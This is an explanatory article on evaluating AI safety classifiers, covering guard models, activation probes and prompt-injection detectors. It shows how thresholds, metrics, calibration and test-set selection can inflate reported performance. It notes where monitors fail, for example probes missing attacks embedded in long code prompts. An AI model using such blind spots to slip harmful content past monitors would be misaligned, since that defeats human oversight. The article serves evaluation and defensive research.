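# How data splits, metrics and score fusion affect the reported performance of AI safety classifiers

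## How a safety classifier is built and tested

An AI safety classifier is a model that scores how harmful a prompt, a model's answer or a piece of media seems, and flags it if the score passes a threshold. "Guardrail", "monitor" and "detector" mean much the same thing. Companies run these classifiers alongside their AI products. Artificial Analysis produced *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* in partnership with NVIDIA, and the comparison includes NVIDIA's own models. It describes two positions for a classifier. An input guard screens the prompt before it reaches the main model, and an output guard screens the answer before it reaches the user.

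Developers publish test results for their classifiers, often as a single percentage averaged over public benchmarks. That percentage depends not only on the classifier but also on how the evaluator divided the data between building and testing, which errors the metric counts and how heavily it weights them, and how the system combines scores if it uses several detectors.

### Three kinds of classifier

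A fine-tuned guard model is a language model trained further on examples with safety labels. To build Meta's Llama Guard, an early example, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (*Llama Guard*, 2023) collected 13,997 prompts, generated answers with another Llama model, and had an in-house red team label the prompts and answers as safe or unsafe. The guard writes "safe" or "unsafe" as its first token (the word or word fragment a language model produces at each step), and the probability of that token serves as the score. Later guards use far more data. The Qwen team trained Qwen3Guard on over 1.19 million samples (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025) and added a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context or policy.

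A probe is a much smaller classifier that reads the activations of the language model under watch, meaning the numbers which that model computes internally for every token. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their simplest design, the linear probe, multiplies each token's activations *x* by a learned list of weights *w* and averages the results over all tokens. It then adds a constant *b* and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1 with the logistic function σ:

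score = σ(mean of *w·x* over tokens + *b*)

Running a probe takes very little compute because the monitored model has already computed the activations. A linear probe in *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) has 5,377 parameters, compared with about seven billion in Llama Guard.

The remaining kind of classifier needs no training. A developer gives a general-purpose language model the item and instructions for judging it. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, compared such prompted judges with probes and fine-tuned models at spotting conversations that could lead to significant harm. They gave each judge two possible continuations, one calling the conversation high-stakes and one calling it low-stakes, and converted their likelihoods into a probability. Kramár and colleagues instead took the verdict from the text that their Gemini judges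 wrote. This is simpler, but it produces a decision without a score, so there is no threshold to adjust.

### From score to decision

*BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a guard for Bangla-language models, refuses a prompt if its classifier assigns a probability of at least 0.43 to "unsafe". Otherwise, it computes an uncertainty score, one minus the largest probability, and sends the prompt to review if that score is above 0.45. It allows all other prompts. For example, if the classifier assigns probability 0.50 to "safe", 0.40 to "unsafe" and 0.10 to the rest, the guard does not refuse the prompt, but sends it to review because the uncertainty score is 0.50.

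The developers also keep a "deployment profile" with the refusal threshold at 0.35, for operators who want to catch more. Under that profile the guard refuses the same prompt outright, though the classifier has not changed.

Every detector has a rule for turning its output into a verdict, even if it has no explicit threshold. *DARWIN* (2026) lists the rules it applied to six guard models. For Google's ShieldGemma, the rule compares the probabilities of the words "Yes" and "No", which amounts to a threshold of 0.5 on their relative probability. For the other five, the rule takes the verdict from the model's written output, so the model's training implicitly sets the threshold.

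Guards that score an answer while the main model is still writing it need a more elaborate rule. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) produces a probability at every token and stops the answer when one token's probability is very high or when two consecutive tokens exceed a lower threshold. Stopping at a single token above the lower threshold would let isolated spikes cause false alarms, while requiring a long run of high tokens would miss harmful answers only a few words long. *HaloGuard 2.0* adds that a long-run rule would still do well on benchmarks, since very short harmful answers are rare in most test sets.

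### Counting the errors

Take a test set of 1,000 items, 100 of them harmful, and a detector with its threshold fixed.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 (false positives) | 855 (true negatives) | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless items that the detector flags, here 45/900, or 5%. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of harmful items that it misses, here 20/100, or 20%. Recall is one minus the FNR, or 80%. An operating point is a threshold together with the two error rates it produces.

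Precision is the share of flagged items that really are harmful: 80/125, or 64%. F1, the figure that guard developers report most often, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / 1.44 ≈ 0.71

Precision and F1 both depend on prevalence, the share of harmful items in the data, which is 10% in the table. Prevalence varies widely between benchmarks. About 7% of the prompts in ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts to a public chatbot, are toxic, while McKenzie and colleagues balanced their test sets at 50%.

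All these numbers are for a single threshold. Lowering it catches more harmful items but also flags more harmless ones. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots recall against FPR for every possible threshold. The table's results give one point on this curve, at 5% FPR and 80% recall. The area under the curve, called AUC or AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The table's test set contains 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of one harmful and one harmless item, and AUC is the fraction in which the harmful item scores higher, with ties counting as half. Random scores give an AUC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

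A classifier with a high AUC can still perform poorly at a low false positive rate (FPR). McKenzie and colleagues' attention probe, which weights the tokens of a conversation by learned importance, had a mean AUC above 0.95 on their development data. But at an FPR of 1%, their best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, while the best language-model judge caught 55%. They concluded that neither would work alone where a false alarm directly affects a user.

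A single decision rule can greatly change a classifier's error rates. In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) ran 14 guards on 79,331 prompts. When they counted a Qwen guard's "controversial" label as unsafe, its recall was 83.97%, the highest of the 14. When they counted the label as safe, its recall fell to 46.75%, which put it in tenth place. They chose to count it as unsafe because they considered missing harmful content the worse error. Their precision figures imply that the guard flags about 46% of harmless prompts when the label counts as unsafe and about 7% when it counts as safe.

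### Training, development and test data

A developer needs three separate sets of labelled data. The developer uses the training set to fit the classifier's weights. The development set, which many papers call the validation set, is for every remaining choice, including which version of the model to keep, which settings to use and where to set the threshold. The test set, called the evaluation set in some fields, is for measuring the finished classifier's performance. If the developer changes anything after seeing the test result, the test set has become a second development set.

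Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) follow the usual procedure in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* They shuffle the data and use 80% for training, 10% for development and 10% for testing. During training they save the monitor at intervals, keep the saved version with the best AUC on the development data, and report its performance on the test data. They repeat this five times with fresh shuffles to see how much the result depends on the split.

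Shuffling makes the three sets alike, so the test result estimates performance only on more data of the same kind. Kramár and colleagues made their sets differ on purpose to see how their probes would handle unfamiliar material. None of the ordinary harmless prompts in their development set involve programming, while those in the test set are all programming requests. They chose each threshold on the development data alone, by minimising a weighted average of error rates (a form of detection cost) that gave the most weight to flagging ordinary traffic.

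Some thresholds can be set using only the safe prompts in a development set. *DecipherGuard* (2025) describes a filter that flags text to which a language model assigns low probability. The filter's developers score a collection of safe prompts and set the threshold so that the filter flags no more than, say, 1% of them. This limits the FPR on similar prompts but does not control recall.

When labelled data are scarce, a fixed development set may be too small for stable results, so developers use *k*-fold cross-validation. They set the test set aside and divide the remaining data into *k* equal parts, or folds. They train the detector on all folds but one, measure it on the fold left out, and repeat until each fold has been left out once. Then they average the *k* results. With 1,000 remaining items and *k* = 5, they train five times on 800 items and measure on the other 200, so every item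 gets a score from a model that did not train on it. To compare several settings, they repeat the procedure for each and keep the setting with the best average. McKenzie and colleagues used cross-validation to choose which of the 80 layers of a Llama model their probes should read, and selected layer 31.

The developer uses the best cross-validation average to pick the winning classifier, so that average cannot also serve as a test result. A fair estimate needs either an untouched test set or nested cross-validation, which repeats the entire selection in each round and tests the chosen classifier on a fold that was not used to choose it. Random folds have the same limitation as shuffled splits, because items from one source end up in both the training and test data. Leave-one-dataset-out testing avoids this by holding back a whole source dataset in each round.

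When a system has more than one detector, developers also use the development set to choose how to combine them. Score fusion combines the detectors' scores into one, for instance by averaging them. In a cascade, a detector that uses little compute classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a detector that uses more. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) uses both methods. When a probe's score exceeds a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a separate classifier and averages the two raw scores to reach its decision.

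### What "inflated" means

A reported result is inflated if it is better than what the same detector would achieve, at the same threshold, on the data the claim is about. This definition does not depend on how good the detector is. An excellent detector's results can be heavily inflated, while a reported recall of 40% is not inflated if it is accurate.

Chance alone produces some gap between the two numbers. The 80% recall in the table was measured on 100 harmful items, so its standard error is about four percentage points, and a fresh test set could easily have given 76% or 84%. Chance can raise or lower a score. Inflation here means an upward bias that would remain with more data of the same kind, handled in the same way, and it has two causes.

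Choosing a classifier's settings by their test-set results can raise its reported score. Qwen3Guard, for example, has a strict mode, which treats controversial items as unsafe, and a loose mode, which treats them as safe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* uses the better-scoring mode for each of seven English prompt benchmarks and averages the results, which gives the largest model an F1 of 90.0. With the mode fixed, the scores in the same table average 86.2 for strict and 86.3 for loose. PolyGuard, a rival guard in the table, averages 87.0, so Qwen3Guard ranks above it only when the mode is chosen separately for each benchmark.

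The report discloses the procedure in a note and underlines the selected scores. The procedure also has some justification, because the benchmarks define harm differently and an operator could choose the mode that suits its own policy. But the operator would have to choose based on the policy, before seeing any test labels, and the average of 90.0 applies only if that choice is right every time.

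Developers who train many versions of a classifier face the same temptation to report the one with the best test result. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on development data. They note that the version with the best test result was often much better than the one they kept. Reporting that version would have improved the published number without making the probes more useful.

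The other cause of inflated results is a test set that differs from real use, which can happen even when nobody has chosen anything improperly. With its threshold set on development data, the linear probe of Kramár and colleagues missed 13.69% of short attack prompts. It missed 99.13% of attacks embedded in very long prompts full of program code, where averaging over all tokens dilutes the few that matter. A developer who tested only on short prompts could in good faith report a recall of 86%, which would be accurate for short prompts but far too high for a product whose users paste in whole code repositories.

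Unlike selection, this mismatch can also make a detector look worse than it is. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further study flagged 0.7% of ordinary short requests and 6.71% of harmless cybersecurity questions that resemble attacks. A test set made up of such questions would overstate the false-alarm rate in everyday traffic about tenfold.

Overlap, where test items or near copies of them were also in the training data, belongs with this second cause. It makes the test set unrepresentative because real users mostly send prompts that were not in the detector's training data. The two causes need different remedies. A fresh sample from the same source, kept from the developers until the detector is final, removes the effect of choices made on the test set. It does not correct for missing long prompts, because a new sample from a source of short prompts will also lack them.

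## Theory: error costs, prevalence and the choice of metric

To choose the better of two operating points, an evaluator must judge how many false alarms are as bad as one missed harmful item and how often harmful items occur. Detection cost combines these two judgements with the false negative rate (FNR) and the false positive rate (FPR).

### Detection cost

Let *M* be the cost of a miss, *A* the cost of a false alarm and π the prevalence. An item drawn at random is harmful with probability π, and the detector misses a harmful item with probability FNR, so misses cost *M* × π × FNR per item on average. The same reasoning for harmless items gives the other half of the formula:

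detection cost = *M* × π × FNR + *A* × (1 − π) × FPR

The example detector in the previous section missed 20 of 100 harmful items and flagged 45 of 900 harmless ones. If a miss costs 10 and a false alarm costs 1, its errors cost 20 × 10 + 45 × 1 = 245 over the 1,000 items, or 0.245 per item.

The detection cost of 0.245 can be judged against the cost of having no detector. Flagging nothing misses every harmful item and has a cost of *M* × π, here 1.0 per item. Flagging everything has a cost of *A* × (1 − π), here 0.9 per item. The normalised cost is the detection cost divided by the lower of these two costs, here 0.245 / 0.9 = 0.27. A perfect detector has a normalised cost of 0. A value above 1 means that the operator would do better to flag everything or flag nothing than to use the detector.

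When harmful items are rare, flagging nothing is usually the cheaper default. Dividing by *M* × π then gives a simpler expression:

normalised cost = FNR + β × FPR, where β = *A*(1 − π) / (*M*π)

The costs and the prevalence now affect the metric only through β, so all combinations of them with the same β give the same metric, as Ferrer (2022) points out in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*. An evaluator needs to specify only the ratio of the two error costs, not their absolute values. *Is F1 Score Suboptimal for Cybersecurity Models?* (2024) proposes a replacement for F1 based on the same ratio.

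An evaluator can also use the formula to replace the test set's prevalence with that of real traffic. Suppose the example detector keeps its error rates of 20% and 5%, but only 1% of real prompts are harmful. Then β is 9.9 and the normalised cost is 0.20 + 9.9 × 0.05 = 0.70. At a prevalence of 0.1%, β is 99.9 and the cost rises to 5.2, about five times the cost of having no detector. Below a prevalence of about 0.6%, running the detector is worse than having none.

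This adjustment corrects only the proportion of harmful items. It assumes that the detector's error rates are the same on real traffic as on the test set, but they may differ if real traffic contains different kinds of harmful items. The Google DeepMind probe described earlier flagged harmless cybersecurity questions far more often than ordinary requests, so its detection cost also depends on the mix of harmless prompts.

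Detection cost has long been used in speaker recognition, where a system must decide whether a given person is speaking in a recording. The US standards institute NIST has run public evaluations since 1996, and its 1999 plan already made detection cost the formal measure. The plan by NIST (2016) assigns equal costs to a miss and a false alarm and uses two prevalences, 1% and 0.5%, which give β values of 99 and 199. The main result is the average of the two normalised costs. With β at 99, an FPR of 1% adds 0.99 to the normalised cost, which cancels almost all the benefit of having a detector.

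### Choosing the threshold

Suppose a detector gives an item a probability *p* of being harmful, and *p* is correct. Letting the item through has an expected cost of *p* × *M*, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *A*. Flagging is cheaper when

*p* > *A* / (*A* + *M*)

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold is 1/11, or about 0.09. If the two errors are equally bad, it is 0.5, the default in many classifiers.

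The rule works only if the detector is calibrated, meaning that its scores match the true probability of harm. Among items with a score of 0.3, about 30% should be harmful. Prevalence does not appear in the rule because a calibrated probability already takes it into account. This becomes visible if the probability is split into its two sources:

*p* / (1 − *p*) = likelihood ratio × π / (1 − π)

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the detector's evidence is among harmful items than among harmless ones. In terms of this ratio, the rule is to flag an item when its likelihood ratio exceeds β.

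Developers often train classifiers on data with a far higher share of harmful items than real traffic has, which makes the predicted probabilities too high in deployment. For example, suppose a detector's raw scores are normally distributed for both harmless and harmful items, with equal spread and means two standard deviations apart. Its developer trains it on a set that is half harmful, and its probabilities are exactly right for that set. The developer then deploys it on traffic with 1% harmful items, where a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm.

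| Rule | FPR | Recall | Normalised cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Flag if the probability exceeds 0.5 | 15.9% | 84.1% | 1.73 |
| Flag if the probability exceeds 0.09 | 56.0% | 98.4% | 5.56 |
| Correct for prevalence, then flag above 0.09 | 1.6% | 44.2% | 0.72 |

At the default threshold of 0.5, this detector is worse than using no detector. The threshold from the cost formula is even worse if the developer applies it to probabilities that are correct only for balanced data. If the developer corrects the probabilities first, the same formula gives the best result these scores allow. This is equivalent to applying a threshold of 0.91 to the original probabilities.

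Scores can be miscalibrated for reasons other than a wrong prevalence, and developers usually correct them by fitting a simple function on labelled data. Platt scaling, a common choice, multiplies the logarithm of the odds *p* / (1 − *p*) by one constant and adds another. Ferrer warns that developers should fit such a function on data other than the test set, because a flexible function can overfit the test labels.

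Calibration can also fail when the data change. Brümmer, Ferrer and Swart (2021), in *Out of a hundred trials, how many errors does your speaker verifier make?*, tested a calibrated speaker verifier on three datasets. On one set of very clean recordings, it separated same-speaker and different-speaker pairs almost perfectly, with an error rate of about 0.1% at the threshold where its FPR and FNR are equal. But its decisions at the theoretical threshold were far worse than decisions that ignored the recordings. A more complex verifier, trained on more diverse data, was much better calibrated on all three sets.

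### Minimum and actual cost

An evaluator who has the test labels can try every threshold and report the lowest detection cost, which is called the minimum cost. The actual cost is the detection cost at a threshold fixed before anyone looks at the test labels. In the table above, the minimum cost is 0.72, but the actual cost would be 1.73 if the developer had fixed the threshold at 0.5.

The difference between a detector's actual cost and its minimum cost is the loss from a badly placed threshold, and a report that gives only the minimum cost leaves out this loss. Minimum cost depends only on how the detector ranks the items, so stretching or shifting all the scores doesn't change it. A detector can therefore have a very low minimum cost even if its developer doesn't know where to set the threshold in use.

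NIST designed its evaluations to measure both. Its 2000 plan required a decision and a score for every trial. NIST calculated the detection cost from the decisions and used the scores to plot one error rate against the other. By 2016, participants submitted the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, and NIST applied the threshold log β itself. Since the 2016 plan gave the β values months before the test, a team that calibrated its scores poorly would have a higher actual cost.

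The *ASVspoof 5* competition (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) ranked detectors of synthetic speech by minimum cost and also reported actual cost. It assumed that 5% of recordings are fake and that accepting a fake is ten times as costly as rejecting a genuine recording, which gives a β of 1.9. Its formula calls the rejection of genuine speech a "miss", so its names for the two errors are the reverse of those used here. For the first time, the organisers encouraged teams to submit calibrated likelihood ratios, but they did not require them.

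The gap between minimum and actual cost can be large. For example, the detector entered in the competition by *ASASVIcomtech* (2024) had a minimum cost of 0.66 on the final test data, better than the 0.71 of an official baseline system. Its actual cost was 1.00, the same as accepting every recording as genuine. In the earlier progress phase, its minimum cost was 0.46 and its actual cost was also 1.00. Calibration was optional, so the gap may partly be due to nobody having tried to put the scores on the right scale, which is often easy to fix. But the minimum cost does not show that the detector, as submitted, was useless at the competition's threshold.

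### How AUC can mislead

AUC also depends only on ranking. The detector with the two normal distributions has an AUC of 0.92, but its recall is only 37% at an FPR of 1% and 14% at an FPR of 0.1%. Even at the ideal threshold, its normalised cost in the table above is 0.72, so it removes only 28% of the cost of having no detector.

AUC averages recall over all false positive rates from 0 to 100%, most of which are too high for any product to use. The range below 1% makes up one hundredth of that average, so going from no recall to perfect recall throughout this range would change AUC by at most 0.01.

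A detector with a lower AUC can be more useful. For example, a detector might score half of all attacks above every harmless item, while its scores for the other half have the same distribution as those for harmless items. Its AUC is only 0.75, but it catches half of all attacks with no false alarms, and its normalised cost in the same traffic is 0.50.

Real detectors of prompt injection show similar reversals. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or other text that an application passes to a language model. In *PromptShield*, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark around low false positive rates, arguing that attacks are rare and that a model provider would not accept a detector that blocks 3% of harmless use. The benchmark includes ordinary chatbot conversations, which almost never contain injections and which a provider's detector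 must not flag. The researchers trained their own detectors on one group of datasets and compared them with existing detectors on about 24,000 items from other datasets.

| Detector | AUC | Recall at 1% FPR | Recall at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptShield, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 94.8% | 65.3% |
| PromptShield, FLAN-T5-large | 0.985 | 55.6% | 40.6% |
| PromptShield, FLAN-T5-base | 0.971 | 70.7% | 34.7% |
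| PromptShield, FLAN-T5-small | 0.942 | 7.6% | 3.1% |
| PromptGuard | 0.874 | 12.8% | 9.4% |
| InjecGuard | 0.765 | 20.4% | 6.6% |

The smallest FLAN-T5 detector has a far higher AUC than InjecGuard but catches less than half as many attacks at an FPR of either 1% or 0.1%. PromptGuard, a detector from Meta, also has a higher AUC than InjecGuard, but it catches fewer attacks at an FPR of 1% and more at 0.1%. An operator therefore has to know roughly which FPR is right before choosing between PromptGuard and InjecGuard.

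Detection cost can show which threshold is better for a given deployment. Suppose the error rates of the largest PromptShield model carried over to traffic with 1% attacks, and a miss counted as much as ten false alarms. The model's normalised cost would then be 0.15 at an FPR of 1% and 0.36 at an FPR of 0.1%. If only 0.1% of traffic were attacks, those costs would be 1.05 and 0.45. The looser threshold is better at the higher attack rate, but at the lower rate its cost is above 1, which is worse than having no detector.

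PromptGuard also illustrates the threshold problem. At its default threshold of 0.5, it caught 22.8% of attacks and flagged 2.9% of harmless items. To bring its FPR down to about 1%, Jacob and colleagues had to raise the threshold to 0.99988, which reduced its recall to 12.8%. Meta had reported 71% recall at the same FPR on its own data. If 1% of items were attacks and a miss counted as much as ten false alarms, PromptGuard's normalised cost would be 1.06 at the default threshold and 0.97 at the stricter one, about the same as using no classifier.

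Jacob and colleagues set every detector's thresholds on the evaluation data, so the recall figures in this benchmark have the same weakness as minimum cost. They write that they should have used their validation data instead. All the detectors had the same advantage, so the comparison is reasonably fair, but an operator who fixed a threshold in advance would get a somewhat different FPR.

Recall at a very low FPR is also hard to measure. With 1,000 harmless test items, an FPR of 0.1% means one false alarm, so one unusual item can move the threshold a long way. Some detectors in the benchmark gave the highest possible score to so many harmless items that they could reach an FPR of 0.05% only by flagging nothing. Jacob and colleagues recorded these detectors' recall as zero.

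AUC is steadier because it uses every pair of harmful and harmless items. It does not change with prevalence or penalise a detector for miscalibration that a developer could repair in minutes. This makes it useful during development, when designs are still being compared and no threshold has been chosen. Ferrer accepts AUC as a measure of ranking but stresses that it leaves out the choice of threshold, in effect assuming that the operator will always find the best one. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) objects to judging a finished system by metrics that leave out this choice, because users see only its decisions.

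The equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the threshold where FPR and FNR are equal, is another ranking metric common in speech research. According to Brümmer and colleagues, if a detector is perfectly calibrated and both errors cost the same, its share of wrong decisions cannot exceed the EER at any prevalence. But the EER describes only one point on the ROC curve, which may not be the one an operator needs. In *Unmasking Deepfakes* (2025), the speech detector with the lowest minimum cost, 0.117, has an EER of 5.44% and is not among the ten best by EER. The rankings probably differ because the competition's cost formula weights the two error rates unequally, so the two metrics measure different points on the curve. The paper attributes the difference to better calibration, but calibration cannot explain it, because recalibration that keeps the order of the scores changes neither metric.

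### F1 and prevalence

F1 does depend on a threshold, so it avoids one weakness of AUC. Its difficulty is that it weights the errors in a way that is hard to see. If *TP* is the number of harmful items that the detector flags, the definition of F1 simplifies to

F1 = 2 × *TP* / (number harmful + number flagged)

and therefore

1 − F1 = (misses + false alarms) / (number harmful + number flagged)

The numerator of the second fraction is the detection cost, counted in items, with equal costs for both errors. The denominator grows with the number of flagged items, so of two detectors with the same number of errors, the one that flags more has the higher F1. In Ferrer's example, 100 items belong to the class to be detected and 900 do not, and three detectors each make 90 errors. F1 is 0.69 for the detector whose errors are all false alarms, 0.55 for the one with 45 errors of each kind, and 0.18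 for the one whose errors are all misses. That order makes sense if misses are worse than false alarms, but Ferrer argues that the evaluator should then explicitly assign misses a higher cost. If a miss costs twice as much as a false alarm, the normalised costs put the three detectors in the same order.

Precision depends on prevalence as well as on the two error rates:

precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × FPR)

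As harmful items become rarer, the detector has fewer to catch but still raises false alarms on benign items, so precision and F1 fall. On a test set of mostly attacks, almost any detector that flags many items will score high on both.

In *GATE AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) tested a detector of prompt injections and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) on 12,111 samples from 16 public benchmarks. They report that flagging every sample would give an F1 of 84.4%. Recall would then be 1 and precision would equal the prevalence of attacks, π, so F1 = 2π / (1 + π). An F1 of 84.4% therefore implies that about 73% of the samples are attacks.

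They publish results at two thresholds. Their main results use the threshold that gives the highest F1 while keeping the FPR at or below 1%. The other threshold gives the highest F1 without that limit. The lower half of the table shows what the same error rates would mean if 1% of prompts were attacks.

| | FPR limited to 1% | Highest F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 95.4% | 98.9% |
| FPR | 1.0% | 4.2% |
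| Precision on the test set | 99.6% | 98.5% |
| F1 on the test set | 97.4% | 98.7% |
| Precision at 1% prevalence | 49% | 19% |
| F1 at 1% prevalence | 65% | 32% |
| Cost per 10,000 prompts, if a miss costs ten false alarms | 145 | 427 |

At 1% prevalence, 10,000 prompts contain 100 attacks. Compared with a stricter threshold, the threshold with the highest F1 on the test set catches an average of 3.5 more attacks but also flags about 317 more harmless prompts. If a miss counts as much as ten false alarms, the highest-F1 threshold has about three times the total weighted error of the stricter one. On the test set, where 73% of prompts are attacks, it has only about a quarter of the stricter threshold's error under the same weighting.

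Both thresholds use the same detector's ranking of inputs, so AUC cannot distinguish them. F1 can, but its order is right for the test set and wrong for traffic with few attacks. Choosing by F1 alone would select the threshold that raises four times as many false alarms. Goehausen and Sousa avoided this problem by capping the FPR.

Choosing a threshold by F1 also implicitly sets how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. This ratio changes with the detector's best F1, although the actual harm of a miss does not. Flagging one more item, with probability *p* of being harmful, adds 2*p* on average to the numerator of F1 and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 only if *p* is greater than half the current F1, so for calibrated scores the threshold that maximizes F1 is half the maximum F1. A detector whose best F1 is 0.98 reaches it by flagging items scored above 0.49, which is the right threshold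 if a miss is about as bad as a false alarm. One whose best F1 is 0.40 reaches it by flagging items scored above 0.20, which is right if a miss is four times as bad.

F1 still has some advantages. It needs no estimate of costs and allows comparison with many earlier results. Adding thousands of obviously harmless items to a test set would raise a detector's accuracy but not its F1, because correct decisions on harmless items do not enter the formula. Ferrer's comparisons show that F1 and detection cost largely agree on good detectors tested on the same data, and diverge more as detectors get worse. If the test set has the same prevalence as real traffic and human reviewers check every flagged item, precision and recall also describe the reviewers' work quite directly, but most safety benchmarks do not match the prevalence of real traffic. Ferrer and *Good practices for evaluation of machine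 learning systems* both recommend replacing F1 with detection cost in general.

### When nobody knows the costs

One objection to detection cost is that its inputs are guesses. An operator cannot easily say how many refused homework questions are as bad as one answered request for a weapon recipe, and the two errors harm different people. Prevalence is uncertain too, because undetected attacks do not appear in the operator's records. *An Introduction to Application-Independent Evaluation of Speaker Recognition Systems* similarly notes that the parameters of NIST's formula imply one particular use of the technology. A low detection cost under one operator's assumptions may mean little to another.

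Many evaluators respond by fixing the FPR, usually at 1%, and reporting recall. Brümmer and colleagues reply that the decision still depends on costs and prevalence, which are now harder to see, and that a badly chosen FPR does the same damage as badly chosen costs. For the detector with normal distributions two standard deviations apart, at 1% prevalence, an FPR of 1% is best if a miss costs about seven times as much as a false alarm. An FPR of 0.1% is best only if a miss costs about 1.5 times as much, which few operators worried about serious harm would accept. For a stronger detector with the means four standard deviations apart, an FPR of 1% is best if a miss costs about 27 times as much. Using the same FPR for different detectors therefore changes the assumed costs from one to the next, which is Ferrer's main complaint about such metrics.

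A limit on FPR can still be the right choice when it reflects a real constraint. Reviewers may be able to read only a certain number of flagged conversations a day, or users may abandon a product that refuses too many harmless requests. In these cases the operator knows the limit better than the cost of a miss.

A rough estimate of how much worse a miss is than a false alarm is often enough to choose a threshold. With the *GATE AI* error rates and 1% prevalence, the threshold with the higher F1 is better only if a miss is more than about 90 times as bad as a false alarm. An operator who puts this ratio between 5 and 50 can choose the stricter threshold. An operator screening for help with mass-casualty weapons might well put it above 90 and choose the one with the higher F1. At 0.1% prevalence, the break-even ratio rises to about 900.

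Evaluators can also report results for a whole range of assumptions. *A comparison of linear and non-linear calibrations for speaker recognition* (2014) plots the actual and minimum normalised error rates against prevalence, so a reader can find the value for their own use and see how much of the error comes from poor calibration. To get a single number, Brümmer and du Preez (2006), in *Application-independent evaluation of speaker detection*, proposed a metric that can be read as an expected cost over many kinds of use. NIST and the organisers of the fake-speech competition report it under the name Cllr. With *r* as the likelihood ratio that the detector assigns to an item, it is

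Cllr = ½ × [mean of log₂(1 + 1/*r*) over harmful items + mean of log₂(1 + *r*) over harmless items]

A detector that always gives a likelihood ratio of 1, and so provides no information, has a Cllr of 1. Confident mistakes raise Cllr sharply, because a harmful item with *r* close to zero adds a very large term. The *ASASVIcomtech* detector had a Cllr of 1.12 on the final test data, so its scores, taken at face value, were worse than no information. Brümmer and du Preez also showed how to split the metric into one part for ranking and another for calibration. Cllr again averages over many uses, including some that no operator of a safety classifier would consider, but a good Cllr at least requires well-calibrated scores.

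With a single miss cost, an overlooked insult counts as much as an overlooked recipe for a nerve agent. The formula can be extended to give each kind of harmful item its own prevalence, error rate and cost. Wang and colleagues did this in a second part of their competition, where a system could wrongly accept either a fake voice or a different real person. Ferrer's general version also covers more than two decisions, so it could assign a cost to sending a prompt for human review, which F1 cannot represent. Each extension requires estimating more numbers.

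An evaluator who does not want to estimate error costs and prevalence can instead publish the FNR and FPR separately for each kind of item, at a threshold fixed in advance. Operators can then apply their own costs and prevalence. They cannot do this with F1 alone, because many different pairs of error rates produce the same F1.

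## Theory: why choosing on the test set raises the result

A measured result is the true value plus a sampling error that averages zero over many test sets. But if a developer tests several detectors and reports the highest result, sampling error will usually have raised that result, so the reported figure is too high on average. This is called selection bias, or the winner's curse.

### The best of 20 detectors

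Suppose a developer tests 20 detectors on 500 attacks. Every detector has a true recall of 80%, and their errors are independent. The standard error of each result is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.79 percentage points. A single detector has about a 14% chance of catching at least 82% of the attacks, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is about 95%.

The largest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The expected result of the best detector is therefore

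80% + 1.87 × 1.79 points ≈ 83.3%

On new attacks it will catch 80%, the same as the other 19.

| Detectors compared | Expected best result, 500 attacks | Expected best result, 2,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 5 | 82.1% | 81.0% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 81.7% |
| 100 | 84.5% | 82.2% |

The bias grows slowly with the number of detectors. It halves when the developer uses four times as many attacks, because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of attacks.

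Real detectors differ in quality, so choosing the one with the highest test result usually also improves true recall. Suppose the 20 true recalls vary around 80% with a standard deviation of two points. The detector that scores highest on 500 attacks then has, on average, a measured recall of 85.0% and a true recall of 82.8%. The developer was right to choose it but should expect recall 2.2 points lower than the test showed. If one detector is far better than the rest, it will score highest regardless of sampling error, and its result will have almost no selection bias.

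### Correlated errors

Detectors tested on the same attacks tend to miss the same ones, especially if they are versions of one design, so they share part of their sampling error. If the test set happens to contain easy attacks, all 20 results rise together, and this shared rise doesn't affect which detector scores highest. Only the part of the error that differs between detectors contributes to selection bias.

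If the errors of every pair of detectors have correlation ρ, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). Two detectors with 80% recall would both miss 4% of the attacks if their errors were independent. If they both missed 16%, ρ would be 0.75 and the bias would halve, from 3.3 points to about 1.7. Each result would still have a standard error of 1.79 points, because correlation between detectors doesn't make the test set more representative.

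In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated how much the top scores on public leaderboards for language models are biased upward. One of these leaderboards, SWE-bench Verified, ranked 173 systems on 500 programming tasks, with two tied for first at 79.2%. If all 173 had been equally good with independent errors, the top score would have been almost five points too high on average. Using a method that keeps the real correlations between systems and their differences in quality, they estimated a bias of 0.9 points. That is larger than seven of the 13 increases in the leading score during 2025.

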